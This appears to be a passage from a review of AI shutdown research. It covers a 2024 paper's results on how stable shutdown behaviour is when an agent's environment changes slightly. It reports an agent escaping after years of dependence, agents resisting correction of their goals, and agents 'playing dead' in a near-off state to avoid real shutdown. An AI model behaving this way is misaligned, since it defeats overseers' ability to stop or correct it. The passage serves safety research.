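The last assumption looks especially doubtful, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner barrier. Conitzer also describes an agent that stays inside for years while people come to depend on it, and then finds a way out. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its goal, which would make it hard to correct even though it would be easy to stop. Thorstad concludes more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem sometimes have a high "safety tax", meaning they make a system much less useful.

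### Small errors and playing dead

Any of these agents will meet situations that differ slightly from its tests. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines when an agent that shuts down in one world will still do so in a similar one. The paper's standard is lenient, because an agent that resists for a year and then shuts down still passes.

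The first result concerns agents that come close to maximizing a known reward. Suppose every policy within ε of the best one shuts down within *N* steps on average. In a sufficiently similar world, every policy within ε/2 of the best one shuts down within *N* + 1 steps. The result requires that no other state closely resembles the off state.

Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change can make the agent stay on forever. Gunter and colleagues add a state that is almost the same as being off, but the agent earns a tiny reward there and has a small chance of waking up. The best policies now take the agent to this state instead of the real off state. The researchers call this "playing dead".

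A strict ranking with empowerment at the bottom is especially sensitive to errors in the top goal. Suppose a robot has learned what "off" means from examples and can't distinguish it from a standby mode that leaves it 0.01 bits of control. The two options tie on the top goal, so the robot chooses between them by empowerment and picks standby every time. The opposite error, in which the robot sees a tiny difference on the top goal where none exists, does as much damage because that difference overrides every lower goal.

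The second result applies to agents with a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the world changes. Suppose there is one off state and the agent enters it with probability *s* at each step. For small enough changes, the probability of ever shutting down falls by at most

$$\frac{1}{s}\Big(1+\frac{1}{s}\Big)$$

times the size of the change, which combines shifts in the agent's inputs with shifts in the effects of its actions. For an agent that shuts down half the time at each step, the factor is 6, and a change of 0.0001 lowers the probability by at most 0.0006. For an agent with a 1% chance at each step, the factor is 10,100, and the same change could remove the guarantee entirely. An agent that shuts down promptly therefore has a much stronger guarantee than one that takes its time.
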